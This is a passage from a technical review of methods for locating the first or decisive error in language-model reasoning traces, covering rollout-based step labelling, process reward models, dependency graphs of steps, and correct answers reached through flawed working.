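If the model has just made a false step but recovers from it one time in five, at least one of 8 rollouts succeeds 83% of the time. The prefix then passes as correct, and the search moves on to the second half. If the prefix is sound but the problem is so hard that the model succeeds only one time in ten, all 8 rollouts fail 43% of the time. The prefix then fails the test, and the search goes back to look for an error among correct steps.

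More rollouts fix only one of these mistakes. It takes 29 rollouts to bring the chance of a false alarm on the hard problem below 5%, but then the prefix with the false step passes 99.8% of the time. No choice of k handles both prefixes well, because the faulty prefix has the better chance of success.

False alarms also add up over a search. If the first error is in the last of 16 pieces, all four tests check sound prefixes. If each rollout from those prefixes has a 0.1 chance of success, the search passes all four tests only about one time in ten. Screening the questions beforehand does little to prevent this, because if the model solves a question 10% of the time, it will almost certainly get at least one right answer in 32 attempts, and the question will stay in the dataset.

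Methods that abandon unpromising lines of work while solving a problem run the same risk. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) points out that rejecting a prefix is safe only when the check is sound, and learned scores generally do not guarantee soundness. Eight failed rollouts do not guarantee it either, because a prefix with a 0.31 probability of success per rollout will fail all eight about 5% of the time.

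Whether a pass after a false step is a mistake depends on what the search is for. In trace B from the previous section, the model makes an error at step 4, repairs it at step 9, and makes the decisive error at step 12. Let the success probability be 0.6 while the work is sound, 0.1 while the first error is unrepaired, and 0 from step 12 on. The search tests prefix 8 first. A checker who judges soundness correctly will reject it, and the search will return step 4. With 8 rollouts, prefix 8 passes 57% of the time, and the search then almost always returns step 12. That pass is wrong as a label for "contains no false step", but it happens to lead the search to the decisive error.

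### Adapting the search to the problem

A success rate of 0.1 can mean different things on easy and hard problems. One remedy is to compare it with the model's success rate from the problem alone. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (Sun, Du and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called EpicPRM, in which a prefix passes only if its estimated success rate is more than half the model's rate with no steps given.

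This handles both cases above. A false step that leaves a 20% chance of success on a problem the model solves 80% of the time fails the test, since 20% is a quarter of 80%. A sound prefix with a 10% chance of success on a problem the model solves 10% of the time passes. They chose the cut-off of one half after examining 1,000 human-labeled steps from PRM800K. Some steps that people had marked wrong still had successful rollouts, so the old test would have passed them.

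The drawback is that the property no longer has an absorbing value. As the prefix grows, its success rate can fall below half of the starting rate and then rise back above that threshold, so there may be several crossings even with perfect estimates.

Sun and colleagues also changed where the search begins, because they found in 22,000 wrong solutions that the first error tended to come earlier on harder problems. Their adaptive binary search makes its first cut a quarter of the way through the solution on hard problems and three quarters of the way through on easy ones. Some of the pattern could come from the rollouts, because false negatives on hard problems also make the error look early.

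The new starting point saved very little. Labeling 800 wrong solutions took 4,204 tests when checking step by step, 2,620 with ordinary binary search and 2,539 with the adaptive version. The solutions averaged only 10 steps, so ordinary binary search already needed few tests. Stopping once a model had produced enough correct rollouts saved more, cutting the total number of rollouts from about 134,000 to 70,000.

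### Pivotal token search

Binary search follows one half of a trace and ignores the other. *Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin, Eldan et al., 2024) describes a method that can follow both. Microsoft developed it to make training data for phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model. The method looks for pivotal tokens, single tokens that sharply raise or lower the success probability.

1. Estimate the success probability at both ends of a stretch of text.
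2. If the two estimates differ by less than a chosen gap, leave the stretch alone.
3. Otherwise, split it in two and repeat from 1 on each part.
4. When a stretch is down to one token and the change across it is still large enough, keep that token.

According to Abdin and colleagues, every token this procedure finds is pivotal, but it can miss some pivotal tokens unless the success probability is "near-monotone" from start to finish. This is because the method compares only the ends of a stretch. If the probability falls from 0.6 to 0.1 and returns to 0.6 between them, the ends match and the stretch is not searched further.

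Here is the same procedure on traces A and B, applied to steps instead of tokens, with a gap of 0.2 and exact probabilities.

| Trace | Success probability by prefix | Found | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 (0–3), 0.1 (4–5), 0.6 (6–11), 0 (12–16) | Step 12 | Steps 4 and 6 |
| B | 0.6 (0–3), 0.1 (4–8), 0.6 (9–11), 0 (12–16) | Step 4 | Steps 9 and 12 |

In trace A, prefixes 0 and 8 both score 0.6, so the search skips everything between them and misses the whole dip. It still finds the decisive step in the second half. In trace B, prefix 8 scores 0.1 and prefix 16 scores 0. The difference is below the required gap, so the search skips the second half, even though it is able to search both halves, and misses the repair at step 9 and the decisive error at step 12.

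An example from Abdin and colleagues shows that the probability of success can rise and fall even in a short solution. They sampled 529 completions after each token of a solution by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that does not write long reasoning traces. The probability started at 0.31, jumped when the model happened to write "negative" instead of "product", and fell after a later choice of token.

A pivotal token need not be a mistake. In one example, the model can clear the fractions in an equation by cross-multiplying or by multiplying both sides by each denominator in turn. Both methods are valid, but the model is more likely to make a mistake with the second. A search for the largest drop in success may therefore find a step that contains no error. This is a serious drawback for finding errors, but not for training, where the aim was to steer phi-4 towards methods it carries out reliably.

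### Discarding rollouts that undo the step

Recent work tries to bring rollout labels closer to a human annotator's judgment of the step. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, first address false positives. They sample 8 rollouts after a step and use a language model to check whether each successful rollout explicitly corrects that step later. If it does, they count the rollout as a failure. The step then gets a positive label only if at least one rollout succeeds without correcting it.

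They compared the results with human labels from PRM800K, using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. F1 rose from 0.521 to 0.685 when the general-purpose model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote the rollouts. It rose for all seven models they tried, though by less for those specialised in mathematics. A larger judge was not consistently better.

They then trained reward models on the labels and tested them on ProcessBench, a set of 3,400 solutions in which people marked the first error, if there was one. F1 on this benchmark combines how often a model locates the first error in a faulty solution with how often it accepts a correct one. It rose from 30.4 out of 100 with ordinary rollout labels to 44.3 with corrected ones. In one example, a step in the solution treats 481 as prime, although it is 13 × 37. The reward model trained on ordinary labels scored that step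 88.9 out of 100, and the one trained on corrected labels scored it 42.6.

A judge that looks for explicit corrections will miss unstated ones. A rollout may recompute a number without mentioning the old one, or switch to a method that never uses it, and in either case the false step is still credited with the rollout's success. The judge also checks only the step being labelled. If step 4 is false and step 8 is a harmless remark, a rollout from step 8 that goes back and fixes step 4 still counts as a success for step 8. That is reasonable for labelling steps one at a time, but a binary search that tested the first eight steps as a prefix would have to check whether the rollout corrected any of them.

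The judge cannot detect false negatives, where every rollout fails after a sound step, because there is no correction for it to find. Xie and colleagues note that these later failures are not evidence that the earlier step was wrong. To handle these cases, they train the reward model once, replace any label that differs sharply from the model's score with that score, and train again. Repeating this raised the ProcessBench score to 57.4. The method relies on what the model has learned about correct steps in general and adds no new evidence about the individual trace.

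### Allowing for what the model can do

*SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) measured the errors in rollout labels before trying to remove them. Four models each wrote 8 rollouts from each step of ProcessBench solutions, and the researchers compared the first step with no successful rollout to the first error that people had marked. Each model also attempted every question 16 times from scratch, and *SCAN* calls the model's success rate on these attempts its self-confidence.

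When self-confidence was low, the rollouts tended to place the error too early, as the calculation for hard problems suggests. When it was high, the labels were more accurate overall, and most of the remaining mistakes placed the error too late. These wrong labels were usually close to the true position. A plausible reason for the late labels is that the model can recover from the first error but not from the ones that follow.

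Their method, self-denoising annotation, makes three changes:

- It keeps only questions on which the model's self-confidence is high.
- It divides a step's success rate by the self-confidence, up to a maximum of 1, so that a rate of 0.4 on a question the model solves half the time becomes 0.8.
- It uses these adjusted rates as soft labels from two steps before the apparent error onwards, since the true error may be slightly earlier. Steps before that keep their hard labels.

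On ProcessBench solutions, this reduced the share of noisy labels from 51.8% to 29.4% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, and from 56.2% to 19.1% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

Training on Ding and colleagues' labels raised ProcessBench F1 from 19.9, the untrained model's score when asked to find errors, to 59.1. A fairer comparison is with the same model trained on PRM800K's human labels, which scored 56.5. The result is still impressive for labels that needed no annotators, but the average hides a weakness on hard problems. On olympiad questions, the reward model trained on Ding and colleagues' labels found the first error in 44.2% of faulty solutions, compared with 35.7% for the one trained on human labels. It found more errors partly because it was more inclined to flag any solution as faulty, and it accepted only 47.8% of the correct solutions, compared with 87.3% for the other model.

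SCAN also drops binary search, instead testing prefixes in order from the first step and stopping at the first one where every rollout fails. Ding and colleagues found tree search like OmegaPRM's inefficient at scale because each test has to wait for the previous one. Testing in order finds the first prefix with zero chance of success even if the probability later recovers, so it does not require monotonicity. However, if every rollout from a prefix that could still succeed happens to fail, the search stops too early.

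Adjusting for self-confidence cannot show whether a rollout succeeded by building on the step or by correcting it. A strong model on an easy question may reach the right answer from almost any prefix, in which case the error has no visible effect. Ding and colleagues also note that their method treats every step of a solution as correct if the final answer is correct, so it does not look for false steps that the model repaired or did not use.

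### Long traces from reasoning models

The methods described so far mostly used solutions of ten or twenty steps from models that seldom revise their work. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) sampled rollouts along failed traces from two reasoning models, Qwen3 4B and 8B. They divided each trace into steps of at least 400 tokens and ran 8 rollouts from about every second prefix, then a second round of 16 from some of those prefixes.

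Because the success probability can rise and fall along a trace, they define a prefix's best reachable value as the highest success probability at that prefix or any later one in the same trace. This value cannot rise along the trace, because each step leaves fewer prefixes to choose from. The trace becomes unrecoverable at the first step where the value is 0.1 or less, which is the rollout version of "bad from here to the end".

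Many failed traces have no such step partway through:

- In a capability gap, the value is already at or below 0.1 before the model has written anything. This was the most common kind of failure for both models, and made up more than half of the failed traces.
- In a near miss, the value stays above 0.1 at every tested prefix, and the trace ends wrongly anyway.
- In the rest, the value starts above 0.1 and falls to it or below partway through.

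Only traces in the last group have a point of no return. OmegaPRM always returns a step, so it would return one even for a trace with a capability gap, but the model would probably have failed without that step too.

When a trace had a point of no return, it usually came late. The best reachable value just before that point was usually already low, although in some traces it was still above 0.25. So the step that takes a trace below the threshold is often the end of a decline rather than a single ruinous mistake. Such a step can be a poor candidate for the decisive error, because correcting it may restore only a small chance of success.

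The measurements also show that after one prefix of a real reasoning trace scores zero, a later prefix often scores higher. An earlier method, which picks the first step with the lowest estimated success, rarely picked the same step as Subhnil and colleagues, because with so few rollouts many prefixes score zero and a later one then scores above 0.1. OmegaPRM would treat the first of those zeros it tested as evidence that the error came earlier.

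Taking the highest of many noisy estimates also biases the result upward. Suppose ten later prefixes each have a true success probability of 0.02. With 8 rollouts at each, the chance of at least one success is 80%, and one success in eight gives an estimate of 0.125, enough to make the trace look recoverable. The second round helps, because one success in sixteen gives only 0.0625. Where there was no second round, the method may put the point of no return too late.

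Finding the best reachable value also requires tests all along the trace, so it loses binary search's advantage of needing only a few. Subhnil and colleagues tried to avoid rollouts by using probes, small models that make predictions from a language model's internal activations. No single probe located the step more accurately than a rule that guessed a late position based only on the trace's length.

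Learned estimates of success are also poor at tracking changes from one prefix to the next. Some reinforcement learning methods train a second model, called a critic, to predict the probability of success at every point in a solution. In Wang and colleagues' experiments with a standard critic, its predictions moved in the same direction as the rollout estimates 50.3% of the time early in training and 45.9% at the end. Their redesigned critic reached 52.7% in a separate test on a fixed model.

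## Annotated traces: which wrong steps reach the final answer

A model can reach the right answer by using a particular step or by working around it, and rollouts don't show which. To find out, annotators have to label every step, including those after the first mistake, and identify the earlier steps each one relies on.

In another invented trace, the problem is to find the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to 60 that are divisible by 3 but not by 5. The correct answer is 480.

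| Step | Text | Relies on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Work in blocks of 15. Four numbers qualify in each block. | The problem |
| 2 | In the first block they are 3, 6, 9 and 12, which add up to 32. | 1 |
| 3 | In the next block each number is 15 larger, so the sum is 32 + 60 = 92. | 1, 2 |
| 4 | The third block gives 92 + 60 = 152. | 1, 3 |
| 5 | So far that makes 32 + 92 + 152 = 276. | 2, 3, 4 |
| 6 | This is slow. Add up all the multiples of 3 instead, and subtract the ones that are also divisible by 5. | The problem |
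| 7 | The multiples of 3 add up to 3 × (1 + … + 20) = 630. | The problem |
| 8 | The ones to subtract are 15, 30 and 45. | The problem |
| 9 | These add up to 90. | 8 |
| 10 | 630 − 90 = 540. | 7, 9 |
| 11 | The answer is 540. | 10 |

Step 2 is false because the four numbers add up to 30, but the model drops that line of work at step 6. The answer is wrong because step 8 leaves out 60.

### Labelling the steps after a mistake

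The arithmetic in steps 3 to 5 is correct but uses a wrong number, so the steps could be labeled either right or wrong. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) describes this as a basic ambiguity between a step's local correctness and its contribution to the answer, and avoids it by discarding everything after the first incorrect step. The remaining labels are unambiguous, but in this trace the discarded steps include the decisive error.

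Yang and colleagues keep the steps that follow an error. They count a step as wrong if it builds on the error (error propagation) and as right if it corrects the error or starts a sound new approach (error cessation).

The choice of rule makes a large difference to the example.

| Rule | Right | Wrong | No label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at the first error | 1 | 2 | 3–11 |
| Everything from the first error on is wrong | 1 | 2–11 | None |
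| Propagation and cessation | 1, 6, 7 | 2–5, 8–11 | None |

Under the last rule, the labels change from right to wrong twice, at step 2 and at step 8. A binary search for a live error would test prefix 5 first, find it bad, and end up at step 2.

In an example that Yang and colleagues print in full, the model has to find the second-fastest of five runners. At step 5 it calculates 4 ÷ 2.5 as 0.625 instead of 1.6, and in steps 6 and 7 it ranks the runners using that speed. In step 8 it checks its work but divides the numbers the wrong way round, gets 0.625 again, and concludes that the calculations are correct. It notices the mistake in step 9. Steps 5 to 8 are therefore wrong, and steps 9 to 11 are right.

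The labelling model's instructions are slightly stricter than the paper's rule. After an error, a step counts as right only if it makes a correction or introduces a new idea. If steps 7 and 8 in the table were swapped, the correct total of 630 would count as wrong, even though it has nothing to do with the missing 60. *AudioProcessBench* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning about sound recordings, handles this case better. It counts a later step with no mistake of its own as wrong only if the step adopts the earlier error as a "load-bearing premise". Such a step also gets the same error type as the original mistake, so its label gives a clue to where the trouble began.

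Yang and colleagues used OpenAI's o1 to label the steps in their data according to their rules. Human checkers accepted 96.3% of its labels on a test set, compared with 72.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 66.8% for GPT-4o. The checkers saw the model's explanation with each label, which may have made them more likely to agree, but they did so for all three models.

A process reward model trained to handle self-correction better than existing ones reached an F1 of 0.828 on 800 solutions with step labels, against 0.768 for the best alternative. It had some advantage, because the test labels followed the same rules as its training labels.

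The labels after the first error improved training only a little. When Yang and colleagues trained the reward model on the same solutions without those labels, its choice among 64 solutions was right 78.0% of the time on one set of competition problems, instead of 79.2%. On a harder contest with 30 problems, it got 6 right instead of 7. The later labels matter more for finding errors, because they are the only record of what the model that wrote the solution corrected or got wrong after its first error.

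The same team measured how much rollout labels depend on the model that writes the rollouts. When two models each wrote rollouts for the same 1,000 solutions, their hard labels agreed on only 79% of the steps, and agreement fell as the solutions got longer. Some of the disagreement is sampling noise, which would appear even between two runs of one model. But longer solutions also tend to involve more self-correction, and whether a particular mistake gets corrected depends on the model. Labelling about a million steps with 8 rollouts each took roughly 23,000 hours on A100 graphics processors.

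### Human labels on long traces

*Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) used human annotators instead. Its dataset, DeltaBench, has 1,236 traces from three early reasoning models: QwQ-32B-Preview, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. Labelling every sentence would have taken too long, so GPT-4 first grouped the text by sub-task into about 16 sections per trace. For each section, annotators recorded whether the model changed strategy, whether the work was useful for reaching the right answer, where the first error was, and whether any reflection was correct.

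On average, 27% of the sections were not useful, and 67.8% of the reflections did not lead to the right answer. The second figure is high partly because the team used automatic checks to select traces likely to contain errors, and a reflection in a trace that ends with a wrong answer cannot have led to the right one.

In mathematics, the most common errors were faulty reasoning (25.3%), misunderstanding the problem (15.7%) and miscalculation (15.4%). A miscalculation is often visible in a single line, but a misunderstanding usually isn't. This may partly explain why models did poorly when He and colleagues asked them to find the faulty sections. The best of them, GPT-4 Turbo, had an F1 of 40.8%, although much stronger models have since replaced all the ones they tested.

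DeltaBench does not record which sections of a trace rely on which others, so it can show how many errors a trace contains but not which of them the answer depends on.

### Recording what each step relies on

Lee and colleagues did record these links. Their framework, ReasoningFlow, turns a trace into a directed acyclic graph, a network whose links all run from earlier steps to later ones. Most steps are single sentences, but a sentence such as "x should be 17, but I should double-check" becomes two steps because it states both a result and a plan.

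The framework distinguishes 8 types of step, including reasoning, plans, recalled facts, assumptions, reflections and conclusions, and 14 types of link between steps. A link can connect a premise to a result that follows from it, a plan to the step that carries it out or to the alternative that replaces it, or a claim to a later step that contradicts it. The steps linked to a given step should contain everything needed to judge it and nothing more.

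Four of the researchers annotated 31 traces by hand, about 2,100 steps in total, with two people working separately on each trace. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (0 is chance level, 1 is perfect), was 0.89 for step types and 0.92 for links, so people can apply the scheme consistently.

Five models each answered 252 questions: 30 from a 2024 mathematics contest, 198 graduate-level science questions, and 24 debate topics. Three of the five were reasoning models (QwQ-32B, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B). Models from Google's Gemini 3 family then annotated the resulting 1,260 traces, which contained about 248,000 steps.

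For the mathematics and science questions, Gemini 3 Flash also judged whether each reasoning step was valid. Its input was limited to the question and the earlier steps at most two links away, because the full trace would have been too long. Lee and colleagues call a step a direct error if it is wrong even though its premises are correct, and a propagated error if it follows correctly from an incorrect premise. This is a good way to resolve the ambiguity about later steps. In the example, steps 2 and 8 are direct errors, and steps 3 to 5 and 9 to 11 are propagated errors.

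### What became of the errors

Lee and colleagues used these links to determine what happened to each wrong step in the reasoning models' traces. On average, 79.6% were unused, meaning that the final answer did not rely on them. Another 6.0% contributed to an answer that was still correct, and 14.4% contributed to a wrong one.

These percentages weight six combinations of model and dataset equally, although the smallest has 61 errors and the largest 3,398. If all 8,134 errors count equally, 82.8% were unused, 6.0% fed into a correct answer and 11.2% into a wrong one. The conclusion is the same, but the breakdown varies by model in ways the averages don't show.

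| Model | Contest errors | Unused | Fed a wrong answer | Science errors | Unused | Fed a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 123 | 79.7% | 10.6% | 3,398 | 82.8% | 11.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 215 | 89.3% | 7.0% | 2,928 | 86.4% | 8.3% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 61 | 63.9% | 32.8% | 1,409 | 75.2% | 17.1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B (not a reasoning model) | 83 | 33.7% | 62.7% | 438 | 39.0% | 37.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (not a reasoning model) | 200 | 90.0% | 10.0% | 405 | 28.9% | 59.5% |

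Qwen2.5-32B best fits the older view that a mistake usually carries through to the answer. DeepSeek-V3 wasn't trained as a reasoning model, yet 90% of its errors on the contest were unused. Among the reasoning models, gpt-oss-120B made the fewest errors, but more of them reached the answer.

About 95% of the reasoning models' errors come from the science questions, which are multiple choice. A model can get the structure of a molecule wrong and still choose the right option, so some of the errors that fed into correct answers were probably harmless because of the format.

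The figures of 14.4% and 11.2% also combine successful and failed traces. Errors in successful traces can't have contributed to a wrong answer, so the share of errors that did must be higher among failed traces alone. Lee and colleagues don't report that share, which is the one that matters to someone trying to find out why a trace failed.

A missing link is the most obvious way for this kind of analysis to go wrong, because it can make a used error look unused. Compared with the human annotations, the best model's links had an F1 of only 0.65. The score was 0.87 when a person corrected a model's annotation instead of starting from scratch, but that is an easier test to do well on. To check the main result directly, the researchers looked at 30 errors that the graphs showed as unused:

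- In 12 cases, the model had switched to another strategy.
- In 10, it had explicitly corrected the step.
- In 3, it had rejected the assumption behind the step.
- In 2, the step was an irrelevant fact.
- In the last 3, the annotation had missed a link.

About one in ten was a mistake. With a sample of 30, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 27%, but even then, well over half of all errors would still be unused.

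In a second round of annotation, GPT-5.1 annotated DeepSeek-R1's contest traces. The share of unused errors hardly changed, from 89.3% to 89.7%, but the share that fed into a wrong answer fell from 7.0% to 1.1%, and the share that fed into a correct one rose from 3.7% to 9.2%. The finding that most errors go unused looks solid, at least for these models, but how the remaining errors split between wrong and correct answers depends heavily on the annotator.

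The judge's validity labels were less reliable than the structural annotations. People who reviewed 153 steps the judge had flagged agreed that 61.4% were errors, considered 19.0% to be errors to some extent, and rejected the other 19.6%. They did not review the steps it had passed, so it is unclear how many errors it missed. The five models that wrote the traces are now old, and all have open weights. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that closed models may behave differently.

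### Corrections made along the way

Reasoning models often check a single result soon after writing it. Lee and colleagues found an average of 19.1 such local checks per trace, compared with 6.1 checks of a whole answer. When a local check led the model to explicitly contradict the earlier step, 64% of the original steps were valid, compared with 84% of their replacements. The replacements were also more likely to contribute to a correct final answer (20% compared with 5%).

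Corrections clearly help, but nearly two thirds (64%) of the "corrected" steps were valid in the first place. The model's own comments are similarly unreliable. Of the steps it commented on favourably, 78.1% were correct, compared with 66.2% of those it expressed uncertainty about and 45.6% of those it rejected or doubted. Searching a trace for "wait" or "that's not right" would therefore turn up many valid steps and miss errors that the model does not flag, like the one in step 8 of the example.

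### Walking back from the answer

Take the 11-step trace again, and suppose the answer key gives 480. Reading from the top leads to step 2, as binary search did. Starting at the answer and following the links backwards, as in algorithmic debugging, works better:

1. Step 11 repeats the result of step 10, which is 630 − 90. The subtraction is correct, so at least one of the two numbers must be wrong.
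2. The 630 comes from step 7, and it is right.
3. The 90 comes from step 9. Its addition is correct, so the mistake must be in the list it adds up.
4. The list comes from step 8, which relies only on the problem. It leaves out 60, so this is where the error began.

Steps 1 to 6 never come up.

The walk has to follow only links from premises to results. Step 7 carries out the plan in step 6, and the model made that plan because the work up to step 5 was slow. Following every link would therefore lead from step 7 to the plan, then to the abandoned branch, and eventually to step 2. This is a good reason to distinguish types of link, as ReasoningFlow does, instead of recording only that two steps are related.

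People find these links hard to reconstruct from plain text. *When the Chain Breaks* surveyed nine experienced users of reasoning models, and four said they couldn't trace conclusions back to their premises in a trace with self-corrections and changes of direction.

A graph also makes it possible to measure how much of a trace contributes to its answer. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) defines flow coherence as the share of steps that lie on a path from the problem to the final answer. In the example, 5 of the 11 steps lie on such a path if only premises count as links. The paper also defines the failed-step fraction as the share of steps that belong to failed attempts.

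### When an abandoned branch matters

Walking back can miss an error that leads the model to abandon a good approach. Suppose the model had finished adding up the blocks and got 488, given up on the approach because 488 is not a multiple of 3, and then made the mistake in step 8. The final answer still wouldn't rely on step 2. But if step 2 had been right, the blocks would have added up to 480, and the model would probably have stopped there, so step 2 is arguably the decisive step.

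However, giving up on a promising approach may not cause many wrong answers. *ARBOR* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied traces by the reasoning model Qwen3-8B on logic-grid puzzles, planning tasks and the 24 Game, where the player combines four numbers to make 24. A language model translates each step into a standard form with at least 89% accuracy. Ordinary code then builds a tree of the results and hypotheses so far and calculates whether each branch can still lead to a correct solution. No language model has to judge validity, but the method works only for problems that a program can solve.

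Among traces of the same length on the same task, the odds of a wrong answer rather than a right one were 2.9 times as high if the trace contained a result that didn't follow from what the model had established. The odds were only 1.07 times as high if the model had abandoned a branch that could still have succeeded, and 0.87 times as high if it had rejected such a branch for a false reason. These are associations, but they suggest that an analysis that ignores abandoned branches will rarely miss the cause of a wrong answer, at least on puzzles like these.

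The main effect of abandoning a good branch was lost time. The model typically spent about 21% of the trace elsewhere before it returned to the branch or the trace ended.

Leaving a branch can be the right choice. A common way to detect premature switching is to look for words such as "alternatively", but Li and colleagues found that half of the steps this method flagged left a branch that could no longer succeed.

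A step can also influence what the model writes later without serving as a premise. Lee and colleagues compared their links with a method that blocks the model's attention to one step and measures how much its predictions for a later step change. The size of this effect predicted the links in the text little better than choosing the nearest earlier steps. The graph therefore describes the written argument. It can show that the answer doesn't logically depend on an abandoned error, but not that the model would have written the same thing without that error.

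### Assumptions that are false on purpose

To prove that no square number leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 4, a model might start by writing "suppose that m² = 4n + 3 for some whole numbers m and n". No such numbers exist, but the model assumes they do only to derive a contradiction. It then deduces that m must be odd and that the square of an odd number leaves a remainder of 1, which contradicts the assumption. A checker that looks for the first false statement would flag the assumption as an error, even though the proof is valid.

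Lee and colleagues found 161 proofs by contradiction in their traces and 2,514 patterns that worked through alternatives by assuming one at a time, as in "if it were 4 … otherwise, if it were 6". Together, these account for 41.9% of the steps they labelled as assumptions.

The solution is to judge such steps as conditional statements. "m is odd" then means "if m² = 4n + 3, then m is odd", which is true. The graph shows which steps depend on the assumption and so need this reading. Walking back needs the rule too, because if a proof by contradiction contains a real mistake, the walk has to find the faulty deduction, and a checker that tests whether each line is true would flag the assumption instead.

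Conversely, a step can be wrong because it ignores an assumption. In one logic puzzle from Li and colleagues, the model splits the problem into two cases at step 66. At step 90 it contradicts the assumption of the case it is working on, and at step 112 it correctly rules that case out. A process reward model missed the error at step 90 and flagged step 112 instead. That reward model was made for mathematics, so a logic puzzle is a hard test for it, but the mistake is understandable because neither step can be judged without knowing which case it belongs to.

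### Deleting what the model has retracted

Once a trace contains a false step, Jia and colleagues treat every longer prefix as erroneous, on the principle that a chain is only as strong as its weakest link. They concede in an appendix that the strict form of this principle fails when the model can backtrack, because a trace with a correct answer may contain errors that the model later fixed. They therefore propose an extension, which they have not tested, that applies the principle only to the graph of claims the model has not retracted.

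Call this graph G. Each claim is a point in the graph, and an arrow runs to it from every claim it follows from. Let y(G) be 1 if any claim is false or doesn't follow from the claims pointing to it, and 0 otherwise. If a graph G₁ is contained in a larger graph G₂, then any error in G₁ is also in G₂:

y(G₁) ≤ y(G₂) whenever G₁ ⊆ G₂.

If a model never retracts anything, each step only adds to the graph, so y can never go back from 1 to 0. When the model drops a line of work, the claims in it disappear from the graph and y can return to 0. In the example, y becomes 1 at step 2, returns to 0 at step 6, and becomes 1 again at step 8. The labels under Yang and colleagues' rules show the same changes.

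Jia and colleagues suggest converting each prefix into its current graph, writing the graph out as an ordinary derivation without backtracking, and scoring it with a reward model. If the estimated probability of error falls after a step, the step has improved the derivation, and if it rises, the step has introduced or worsened an error. This method scores every prefix, whereas binary search would score only some of them.

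The rule about contained graphs suggests a way to use binary search safely, though the paper doesn't propose it. The search would cover only the steps that the final answer relies on, in the order the model wrote them. In the example these are steps 7 to 11. Any opening part of this list is contained in every longer one, so if one contains an error, all the longer ones do too. The first test covers steps 7 and 8 and finds an error. The second covers step 7 alone and finds none, so the search returns step 8.

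This works because all the deleting happens before the search begins. The result is the earliest error that the answer relies on, usually a much better candidate for the decisive error than the earliest error in the trace. It may still be harmless, since some answers that rely on an error are correct anyway. Building the graph costs extra. ReasoningFlow's graphs cost about $2,600 to build and annotate for 1,260 traces, or roughly $2 each, at the prices of the time. That is cheap compared with a mathematician's time, so the method makes most sense when models draw the links and a person makes the few judgments that remain.

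Repaired errors also create false labels when developers train reward models from final answers alone. Jia and colleagues, for example, treat a trace with a correct answer as free of errors, even if the model made a mistake and fixed it. To measure the harm from such labels, they replaced up to 20% of the correct solutions in a training set with solutions that contained errors, but kept the label "correct". The reward model's F1 at finding first errors fell only from 64.3 to 62.0. However, the solutions came from PRM800K, so they were short and rarely included self-correction. A long trace can contain many repaired errors, and a method that uses only final answers would count each one as a correct step.

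## Correct answers with a false step in the working

A trace can contain a false step and still end in the correct answer. Such a trace has no decisive step because there is no wrong answer to correct, and a binary search has no bad final prefix to start from. The first false step still matters to readers who want to rely on the argument as well as its conclusion, and to developers who reward correct answers and may also be rewarding bad working.

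### How often it happens

For *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) collected solutions by twelve open-weight models to four sets of problems. They asked experts with doctoral-level training in mathematics to mark the earliest error in each solution. Among solutions with a correct final answer, the share that contained an error rose steeply as the problems got harder.

| Problem set | Level | Correct answers with an error in the working |
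|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Grade school | 3.5% |
| MATH | Competition | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench | Olympiad | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH | Olympiad | 51.8% |

These aren't natural rates for any one model. Zheng and colleagues balanced the sample between right and wrong answers, and avoided taking too many solutions from the weakest or strongest models. They also dropped about 30% of the solutions because fewer than three annotators, out of up to five, agreed on a label. They count leaving out a justification that the solution needs as an error, so some of these errors are gaps and not false statements.

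Solutions to harder problems are longer, which leaves more room for slips, but the share would rise even without that. Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, write α for the probability that a model's reasoning is sound and ε for the probability that flawed reasoning reaches the correct answer anyway. If sound reasoning always succeeds, the flawed share of correct answers is

ε(1 − α) / (α + ε(1 − α)).

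Suppose a fraction α of solutions are sound and always reach the correct answer, while flawed solutions reach it with probability ε. If ε is 0.1, flawed solutions produce about 1% of correct answers when α is 0.9, 9% when α is 0.5, and 47% when α is 0.1. Sound solutions are rarer on hard problems, so flawed ones make up more of the correct answers there, even if flawed reasoning succeeds no more often than it does on easy problems.

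In their own sample from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model, Claude judged 26% of the correct responses to be flawed.

### Gaps and shortcuts

Many of these flaws are not false steps in the sense used so far. In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) sorted 131 flaws from a 4-billion-parameter model's solutions that reached the correct answer into six kinds. Only 15 were plain errors that did not affect the answer, such as finding x = −5 instead of 5 when the question asks for |x|. The most common kind, with 34, was using an operation without checking that it was allowed, such as dividing by x without ruling out x = 0. Another 21 were "miracle steps", where the correct result appears after working that does not lead to it.

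They also tested stronger models on 32 questions for which all of the small model's correct answers had involved flawed reasoning. GPT-5's working was flawed in 4 of its 29 correct answers, and o4-mini's in 12 of its 25. These rates are probably higher than usual because the questions were selected for flawed reasoning.

In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) looked for shortcuts, which they define as searching, guessing or recalling an answer to get past the step that a question is meant to test. An automatic judge found shortcuts in 2.2% of solutions to common problems, 28.3% on olympiad problems, and 37.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions in many subjects. Depending on the model, 8.2% to 44.1% of correct answers used a shortcut. The true figures may be higher, since the judge caught only 61% of the shortcuts experts had identified.

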